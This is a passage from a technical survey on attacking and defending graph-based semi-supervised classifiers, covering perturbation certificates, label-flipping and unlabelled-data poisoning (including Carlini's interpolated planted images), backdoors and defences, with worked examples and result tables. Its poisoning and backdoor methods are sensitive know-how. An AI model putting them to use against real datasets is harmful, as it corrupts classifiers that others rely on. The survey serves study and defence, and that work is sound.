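Here *f* holds the propagated values. If the graph is treated as an electrical network with every labelled node grounded and one amp flowing into *t*, then *g* is the voltage at each node. For the target u₂ in the original chain, *g* is 2/3 at u₁, 4/3 at u₂ and 0 at A and B.

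| Edge | Difference in *f* | Difference in *g* | Effect on u₂ per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–u₁ | 1/6 | −2/3 | +0.11 |
| u₁–u₂ | 1/6 | −2/3 | +0.11 |
| u₂–B | 2/3 | 4/3 | −0.89 |

The weak edge next to B matters eight times as much as either of the others, because most of the drop from 1 to 0 happens there. An attacker gains most from edges near the target that join nodes with very different values, which are the edges that cross the boundary between classes.

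Brown and colleagues train their graph layer with exact gradients, which they derive by treating each point's list of nearest neighbours as fixed. This is accurate for tiny moves, but a larger move can replace one neighbour with another, removing one edge and adding a new one at full strength. An attacker who follows only the gradient will miss these jumps.

### How far the points may move

The chain has only two unlabelled nodes, so one edge can decide a label. In a large graph, many paths lead from each node to the labelled ones, so moving a point slightly should matter less. Thorpe and Wang (2021) proved a version of this for the harmonic method in *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs*.

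Their attacker may move every point in the graph, each by a Euclidean distance of up to *r*. The graph links points that lie within about a distance ε of each other. (This ε is the length of an edge and not the attacker's budget.) A random share β of the points has labels. If

$$r<c\,\sqrt{\beta}\,\varepsilon,$$

then with high probability no value changes by more than

$$\delta=\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt\beta}\,\log\frac{\sqrt\beta}{\varepsilon}.$$

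The proof compares the propagated values on both graphs with a smooth function that gives the true label at each location. When the points are a random sample and enough of them have labels, the values on the original graph lie close to this function. Small moves leave the points looking almost like a random sample, so the values on the altered graph also lie close to it, and therefore to the values on the original graph.

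Rounding the values to two classes can still flip the labels of points whose true value is near ½. Their share of the data is at most proportional to δ.

The guarantee gives no numerical bound without values for the constants *c* and *C*, which depend on the dimension and density of the data. It excludes points near the edge of the region that the data occupy. It also assumes that the data fill one connected region without empty parts, and that the true label changes gradually across it, so the theorem does not cover two classes separated by an empty gap, the ideal case for label propagation. The permitted move is also short, at most 0.1*c* times the edge length if 1% of the points have labels.

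### Propagation against nearest-neighbour voting

The natural alternative to label propagation is voting, which gives each point the most common label among its nearest labelled examples. Thorpe and Wang compare how many neighbours each method needs for a robustness guarantee. For *N* points, *L* of them labelled, voting needs on the order of √(*N* log *N*) neighbours and propagation on the order of (*N* log *N*)/*L*.

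For a million points, half of them labelled, the formulas give about 3,700 neighbours for voting and 28 for propagation, ignoring constants. Propagation's advantage depends on having plenty of labels. With only 1,000 labels among the million points, its formula gives about 13,800 neighbours, more than voting needs. The result for voting also holds without a limit on *r*.

Thorpe and Wang experimented on two-dimensional crescents, the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and measurements of abalone, a shellfish. They estimated the constants from a fifth of the labels and used the theory to calculate the largest safe move. They then ran five attacks with moves up to that size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

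| Data | Labels | Largest safe move | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 200 | 0.407 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1,000 | 0.703 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crescents | 400 | 0.0216 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Crescents | 2,000 | 0.0156 | 96.6 | 96.2 |
| Abalone | 100 | 0.0186 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Abalone | 500 | 0.0196 | 70.2 | 69.4 |

More labels increased the safe perturbation size on MNIST, reduced it on the crescents and hardly changed it on the abalone data. Thorpe and Wang state that robustness grows with the square root of the number of labels, but this holds only if the graph's edge length stays the same. More data also allows shorter edges, which reduce the safe perturbation size. For MNIST's 784-pixel digits, the edge length barely changes, so the square-root growth dominates. When the labelled share of the MNIST points tripled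 from a sixth to a half, the safe perturbation size grew by a factor of about √3. In two dimensions the two effects cancel, and the safe perturbation size falls as the total number of points rises.

These safe moves are predictions from the formula, not measured breaking points. The steady accuracy is weak evidence for them, because the attacks were not designed for label propagation. One attack moved each point straight toward the nearest training point of another class. The other four targeted substitute models, such as logistic regression or a neural network. None of the five used the response of the propagated value, as the edge formula does.

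The comparison with voting is more informative because both methods faced the same attacks. Propagation was more accurate on all three datasets under the two attacks that used knowledge of the training data, and its lead widened as the attacks moved points farther, up to a distance of 4 on MNIST. On the abalone data, propagation tended to hold up better under attack as the number of labels increased, while voting did not.

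### Certificates for added and removed edges

In some graphs the edges are given, as when papers cite one another, and an attacker can add or remove them directly. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first method for proving that such changes can't alter a prediction. The user divides the possible edges into fixed ones and "fragile" ones, which the attacker can add or remove. A local budget limits the changes at each node, and an optional global budget limits the total.

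With *m* fragile edges and no budget there are 2^*m* possible graphs, so checking each one is impractical. The method works for models whose scores depend in a simple way on a random walk. The walker starts at the target node *t*, and at each step it follows a random edge with probability α or jumps back to *t* with probability 1 − α. The share of time it spends at each node is the personalised PageRank of *t*, a version of the measure Google used to rank web pages.

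Label propagation fits this scheme exactly. In the form that lets given labels change, with each row of the edge matrix *A* divided by the node's number of edges, the scores are

$$F=(1-\alpha)\,(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1}\,Y .$$

Row *t* of the matrix that multiplies *Y* is the personalised PageRank of *t*, so the score of a class at *t* is the share of time the walker spends at nodes labelled with that class. To change the prediction at *t* from class *a* to class *b*, an attacker needs edges that send the walker to nodes labelled *b* more often. If each visit to a node labelled *b* has a reward of 1 and each visit to a node labelled *a* has a reward of −1, the worst attack is the choice of edges that maximises the average reward. An algorithm finds this choice in four steps.

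1. Start with any set of changes to the fragile edges.
2. Solve a system of linear equations for the expected earnings from each node.
3. At every node, choose the changes that raise these earnings most, up to the local budget.
4. Return to step 2 until the choices stop changing.

With local budgets alone, the result is exact. If the target's class outscores each rival class on the worst graph for that rival, no permitted attack can change the prediction. Otherwise, the algorithm has found an attack that changes it. The best choice of edges doesn't depend on where the walker starts, so one run for each pair of classes covers every node in the graph. With 10,000 fragile edges, a run took a few rounds and finished in seconds.

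For example, in the chain with three equal edges and α = 0.85, u₂ favours label 0 by a margin of 0.060. If the attacker adds one edge from u₂ to A, u₂ favours label 1 by 0.127, so it has no certificate at a budget of one edge.

A global budget makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann relax it to a linear program, which gives a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound still proves that the prediction is safe, but a negative one is inconclusive.

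Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the method on citation graphs with 20 labelled papers per class. They kept enough edges fixed to hold each graph together, and gave the attacker a larger budget at nodes with more edges. At one setting, the attacker could change five edges at a node with ten, and none at a node with five or fewer. Label propagation had clearly fewer certified nodes than a graph neural network that first scores each paper from its text and then spreads the scores by the same random walk. They attribute the difference to the text, which an attacker who changes only edges can't change.

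An attacker who could only remove edges did much less damage than one who could also add them. Nodes whose neighbours within two steps mostly shared their class were harder to attack. For the neural network, lowering α, which keeps the walker closer to the target, increased the number of certified nodes and reduced accuracy by at most half a point. Training against the worst-case graphs also raised the share of certified nodes by around 13%, but this method doesn't apply to label propagation, which has no weights to train.

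A certificate of this kind covers less than someone defending an image collection would need. It applies to graphs with unweighted edges, but moving one image changes the weights of many edges at once. The experiments also count all unchanged predictions, including wrong ones.

### When the true class changes too

If u₂ really has moved next to B, the correct label may now be 0 rather than 1. A limit on the perturbation is supposed to rule out such cases for images, but it often doesn't for graphs, because most nodes have so few edges that a handful of changes can replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

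Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call a prediction over-robust if it stays the same after the true class has changed. The definition requires a reference classifier to supply the true class before and after the attack. A perturbed graph is an over-robust example if the model and the reference predict the same class on the original graph, but only the reference's prediction changes on the perturbed one.

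Nobody has a perfect reference for the correct classes of nodes in real graphs, so the team generated artificial graphs. Each had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes were connected with probability 0.63% if they shared a class and 0.15% otherwise, which gives each node about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other, as in the Cora citation graph. Each node also had 21 numerical features, and a setting *K* controlled how well these separated the classes. The team knew the generating rule, so they could calculate the most probable class of any node and use it as the reference. They then added a new node, connected it to nodes of the other class, and checked when each model's prediction changed.

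With *K* = 0.5, adding three edges changed the true class of 54% of the new nodes, and doubling a node's number of edges changed it for 60%. A model that never changed its predictions in response would still look perfectly robust in a conventional test.

Gosch and colleagues also tested label propagation, both alone and as a last step that smooths a graph network's output. In the smoothing version, the known labels spread along the edges, together with the network's predictions for the other nodes. The table shows results for *K* = 0.5, with as many changed edges as the node has neighbours. The over-robust share is the part of the measured robustness beyond the point where the true class changes. The weak attack connects the new node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. Nettack is stronger and picks edges by attacking a simplified graph network.

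| Model | Accuracy | Over-robust share, weak attack | Over-robust share, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using features only | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| Graph convolutional network | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
| The same, smoothed by label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |

Smoothing cut the over-robust share by about a third under the weak attack and by about two thirds under Nettack. It also raised accuracy by almost 15 points and often improved ordinary adversarial robustness. The features carry little information at this setting, so much of the gain probably comes from the known labels. Most of the nodes had known labels, and the graph network did not use them when it classified a new node.

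Ignoring whether an attack changed a node's true class can reverse a robustness ranking. Under an attack that adds random edges to the other class, a conventional count ranks label propagation as the least robust method by a wide margin. After the correction for changed classes, it is the most robust for *K* up to 0.5, because many of the predictions counted as failures were correct. Under strong attacks aimed at each model, the corrected and uncorrected rankings mostly agreed.

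On real citation graphs, the team could only count how many edges could be added before a prediction changed. On Cora-ML, the median count was above 10 for the graph network's predictions on papers with a single edge. Smoothing lowered the highest counts and left accuracy about the same (86.7% against 87.1%). Without a reference classifier, this is only indirect evidence of less over-robustness, since a lower count could also mean more vulnerability to genuine attacks.

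These figures come from graphs where most papers had labels. In a second setting with 20 labelled papers per class, propagation alone was near chance, at 15.1% accuracy on the seven classes of Cora-ML and 37.5% on the three classes of Pubmed. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the low share of labels. But about 5% of the Cora-ML papers had labels, far more than the ten in 70,000 at which the harmonic method collapsed on MNIST, so other details of the set-up may have contributed. Smoothing still reduced the graph network's extreme counts in this setting and kept its accuracy at about 84%, because the network's own predictions filled in for the missing labels.

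### Neighbours as a defence for image classifiers

A graph can also help defend a network if the neighbours of an attacked image still belong to the right class. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tried this with up to 50 billion web images in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*. They assume that an attack pushes an image off the thin surface on which real photographs lie, and that replacing it with nearby real photographs brings it back.

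Their defence finds the 50 database images whose internal network features are closest to the input's. It then averages the class probabilities that the network computed for those images in advance, giving more weight to confident predictions. The web images have no true labels, so the network's predictions act as pseudo-labels, but the defence uses them for voting and not for training.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The attacker uses ten steps of projected gradient descent and may change the image by up to 6% of its Euclidean length, but doesn't know about the neighbour search. In one test the attacker computes the change on the defended network, and in the other on a smaller network.

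| Defence | Unaltered images | Attack computed on the same network | Attack computed on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Neighbours from 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| Neighbours from 50 billion random web images | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Neighbours from 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| Several crops of the input, without a database | 65.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 |

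Each doubling of the database raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of points, and at equal size, images with relevant hashtags beat random ones by 1 to 4 points. But combining predictions for several crops of the input, a much simpler defence, did almost as well when the attacker used the same network as the defender.

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks for an opponent who knows the defence. One adds the network's loss on the neighbours to the attacker's objective. The other pushes the image's features away from those of its original neighbours, so that the search returns different images. When the attacker had the same database, the defence gave only limited robustness. Accuracy fell as the attacker's database grew, and fell rapidly as it shared more images with the defender's. The protection therefore depends on keeping the database secret. Dubey and colleagues consider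 this practical, because few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images, but concede that the defence breaks against an attacker with full knowledge.

Bao Wang and Stanley Osher replaced a network's last layer with a form of label propagation and reported better robustness, but they trained it with approximate gradients. An attack that follows such gradients can fail because they point the wrong way. Brown and colleagues used exact gradients, which remove that source of error, and their layer withstood attacks better than Wang and Osher's. But those attacks were short, and the gradients don't account for changes in which points are neighbours, so an attack that searches for such changes might still succeed.

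Their layer also puts all the training and test images in one graph when it classifies. A test image's label can then depend on the other test images, so an attacker who submits many images might be able to change the label of someone else's image.

Thorpe and Wang suggest that their theorem may explain why graph layers make networks more robust. The theorem's guarantee holds only when points move less than a certain distance in the space where the graph is built, which for these layers is the network's feature space. An attacker changes pixels, and the network can turn a tiny pixel change into a large move in feature space. If the network stretches distances by a factor of up to 100, a guarantee for moves of up to 0.7 in feature space covers only pixel changes of length up to 0.007. A useful guarantee for the whole system would also need a tight limit on how much the network stretches distances.

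## Tampering with the data from which labels are made

An attacker can move points or edges in a graph without changing the given labels. With access to the training data, they can also change a few of those labels or plant examples in the unlabelled data. Either method can make the final classifier misclassify an unaltered input.

Unlabelled data are easier to tamper with than labelled data. Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that people inspect them less, because a full inspection would remove the reason for using them. Anyone who can upload pictures to the web can therefore contribute to a scraped collection. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, cite a demonstration that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets.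 When an attacker plants an example, the classifier learns whatever pseudo-label the system gives it. Irrelevant images that enter a collection by accident can also do harm, though an attacker chooses images for their effect.

### Flipping a few labels in a graph

In the harmonic method, flipping one label changes each unlabelled node's value by the probability that a random walk from that node stops at the node whose label was flipped. In the four-node chain, changing A's label from 1 to 0 lowers u₁ by 5/6 and u₂ by 2/3, so this one flip changes both predictions.

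Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, studied which labels an attacker should flip to do the most damage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, and with 1,000 labels and 30 flips there are about 10⁵⁷ possible sets. A greedy search repeatedly flips whichever label does the most damage. Their alternative gives every label a probability of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together. It worked better when the attacker could flip many labels.

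On the handwritten digits 1 and 7, flipping three labels cut accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, the same as guessing. According to the paper's abstract, two flips among 50 labels were enough. With 1,000 labels, the attack needed about five flips on the digits and about 30 on a set of news articles. More labels therefore help, because nearby correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones.

Flipping random labels or those of the best-connected nodes did little damage, so a method that copes with accidental labelling mistakes may still fail against flips chosen by an attacker. The attacker doesn't need the true labels of the unlabelled examples. When Liu and colleagues used the method's own predictions instead, the attack flipped the same labels in nearly every case.

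Giving every image the same class would reduce accuracy to 50%. The harmonic method is prone to this when labels are scarce, even without an attack. The attack targeted the plain threshold, so class-mass normalisation might reduce the damage.

An attacker can also change the features of labelled examples without changing their labels. Moving a labelled example away from a cluster, and one from the other class towards it, changes the labels that the cluster receives. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) describes a label attack that takes less computation and needs only common matrix operations.

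### Proofs that flipped labels cannot change an answer

Graph neural networks are also vulnerable to flipped labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an attack in which one flipped label lowered a network's accuracy by more than 17% on a small citation graph. They developed the first exact certificate against such flips. A very wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine, which lets them write the attacker's choice of flips and the training that follows as a single optimisation problem. If the target's score keeps its sign in the worst case, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction.

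Certifying each node separately lets the attacker flip a different set of labels for each node. In practice, the attacker has to choose one set before training, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions a single set can change. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stay the same under the most damaging set, for the two largest classes of the Cora-ML citation graph. With 20 labelled papers, the three columns correspond to one, two and three flips.

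| Network | 5% of labels flipped | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| Network that ignores the edges | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The edges helped, although the graph network's figures varied by 6 to 11 points with only 50 test papers per run. Denser graphs, and graphs in which more neighbours shared a class, also gave better guarantees, but once the attacker could flip a large share of the labels, relying more on the graph made the guarantees worse.

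The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the time to compute it can grow exponentially with the number of labels. It can handle graphs of about the size of Cora-ML.

The voting certificate of Gosch and colleagues, which uses label propagation to supply extra labels, scales much further. Each given label goes to only one of the voting networks, and each network's pseudo-labels come only from its own share of the given labels. A flipped label can therefore change at most one vote, even if it spoils all of that network's pseudo-labels. If 60 of 80 networks vote for one class and 20 for another, 19 flips can't change the result, and 20 can at most produce a tie.

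With *k* networks, the guarantee can never cover more than *k*/2 flips, so a strong guarantee requires many networks and leaves each with few labels. Gosch and colleagues applied the same scheme to edges, giving each network a share of them and then adding predicted ones. Accuracy without an attack was about 80% when the certificate covered labels, 76% for edges and 67% for both. Predicting edges took too much computation for large graphs. The method also depends on neighbours sharing labels, which Gosch and colleagues list as a limitation.

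### Training against wrong labels

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) adapts adversarial training to label attacks. Its method, CoLAT, trains a second network to measure how badly each given label fits the labels of neighbouring nodes. CoLAT changes the worst-fitting labels to whichever class raises the classifier's loss most, trains the classifier on the changed labels, and repeats this throughout training.

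The table gives accuracy in percent on Cora-ML under two published attacks, NTK and SMulti.

| Attack and training | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, ordinary training | 82.7 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| NTK, CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| SMulti, ordinary training | 82.7 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 35.6 |
| SMulti, CoLAT | 83.8 | 78.8 | 74.7 | 67.4 |

CoLAT can raise accuracy even when it increases the number of wrong labels. In one run with 28 poisoned labels, it restored 10 but flipped 13 correct ones, leaving 31 wrong. Accuracy still rose by about 12 points. The remaining errors may have done less harm because they no longer formed the pattern the attacker chose.

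On a graph of actors, where neighbours often belong to different classes, CoLAT raised accuracy under the 30% SMulti attack only from 10.8% to 14.4%. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 29.4% to 27.8%. Both attacks choose their flips using simplified models of a network. An attacker who knew about CoLAT might instead choose wrong labels that fit their neighbourhoods.

### Planting unlabelled images

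Carlini showed that an attacker can control one prediction without changing any of the labels supplied for training. The attacker picks a test image and a wrong class for it, then adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a labelled example of that class into the chosen image. The network learns the labelled example first and gives its class to the nearest planted image. Training on that pseudo-label makes the network assign the same class to the next image. In one run, the label reached the chosen image after about 80 passes through the data.

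The same trick works in a similarity graph. If two examples are 3σ apart, the edge between them has a weight of about 0.0001. Planting two examples evenly spaced between them creates a path of three edges, each with a weight of 0.37. If edge weights are treated as electrical conductances, this path is equivalent to a single edge of weight 0.12, about a thousand times stronger than the original link. Planted examples therefore create new neighbours for labels to spread through, whereas flipped labels spread only through existing ones. Both attacks work because the method assumes that similar examples share a label.

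Carlini tested seven methods on CIFAR-10 and the strongest ones on two other image sets, SVHN and STL-10. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the planted images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, about 50 images on CIFAR-10, and 91% of the time when they made up 0.5%. Accuracy on other images stayed the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

More accurate methods were more vulnerable to the attack. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels and 0.2% planted images, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch and two other recent methods, MixMatch and UDA. It rarely succeeded against four older ones, including Lee's pseudo-labels and virtual adversarial training, and never against Mean Teacher. When Carlini deliberately weakened the three recent methods, they became harder to attack. He suggests that better methods extract more from unlabelled data, including what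 an attacker puts there. He concedes that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods, though he thinks this unlikely.

Increasing accuracy by adding labels had a different effect. The table shows how many of the eight attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded with 0.1% planted images.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
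| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Extra labels protected two of the methods, presumably because the network had less to infer, but FixMatch remained just as vulnerable. Eight attempts are too few to measure small differences. In a larger test, Carlini trained 1,600 FixMatch models on half the data for a quarter of the usual time. The attack succeeded against 51% of them, and its success depended strongly on which images he chose.

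These attacks assume that the attacker knows one of the labelled examples. Without that knowledge, every attempt that planted 1% of the data made the network misclassify the chosen image, and about half produced the intended class.

### Finding the planted examples

Carlini's first defence looks for groups of images that are unusually similar pixel by pixel. It found the simple blends, but an attacker can escape it by varying the colours or positions of the images.

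His second defence monitors training instead. The label of an ordinary unlabelled image depends on many other images, while that of a planted image depends mainly on its neighbours in the series. The defence records how each prediction changes from one pass to the next and checks whether the predictions for a few other images changed in the same way just before. In his experiments, this separated the planted images from the genuine ones perfectly. When the attack had failed, the defence still found every planted image and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the genuine ones. The network has to train twice, once to find the planted images and once without them. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat this defence.

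Backdoor attacks, a related threat, teach a network to give a chosen class to any input with a particular pattern, such as a small patch. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that simple attacks through unlabelled images work consistently if they influence the pseudo-labels and the pattern survives the random distortions used in training. Defences from supervised learning work poorly in semi-supervised learning. According to *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), the usual warning signs, such as poisoned examples forming their own cluster in the network's internal features, disappear there.

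### Whether adversarial training protects the labels

No published experiment appears to have tested adversarial training on pseudo-labels from a poisoned pool. Carmon and colleagues attacked their networks only at test time.

The design of their method seems to protect it only partly from such tampering. Their labelling network labels each web image only once, so a label can't spread step by step through a series of planted images. But an attacker could plant images that fool this network, and the wrong labels would then pass into robust training. Later versions label with FixMatch, which exposes them to Carlini's attack before robust training begins.

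Experiments with given labels show that adversarial training can stop some poisoning, but it has drawbacks. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 network by altering 1% of its training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps, so that the network would misclassify one chosen test image. The victim retrained only the last layer. The paper's defence trains the network to resist simulated poisoning attacks.

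| Defence | Attack success, % | Accuracy, % | Time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.0 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5 | 77.8 | 42 |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10 | 88.6 | 40 |
| Removing images with unusual internal features (spectral signatures) | 0 | 92.1 | 9 |

Each row has 20 trials, so the success rates of 5% and 10% differ by one trial. The filter did best here, but Geiping and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoned images, and this kind of attack is easy to filter. When the victim trained a whole network from scratch, training on simulated poisons protected it much better than the filters did.

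The protection also depends on the kind of change. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had altered to ruin accuracy on clean test images. Training against per-pixel changes gave 78.6% accuracy when the poison also had a per-pixel limit, but only 10.0%, the level of guessing, against one poison with a Euclidean limit. Training against Euclidean changes gave 77.2% against that Euclidean poison, but 13.3% against a different per-pixel poison. The paper's method trains against several kinds of change at once. It also discards labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled, which makes it the most similar existing method to robust self-training on poisoned data.

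Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for backdoors in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They found that adversarial training against spatial changes to an image gave notable protection from backdoors that use patch patterns, and that combining several kinds of adversarial training protected against a wider range of attacks.

Other attacks target adversarial training itself. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes altered training images that make adversarial training ineffective, including the TRADES method, whose loss Carmon and colleagues use. Training for robustness at test time may also make networks more vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several experiments in which this happened to networks trained to resist some adversarial attacks.
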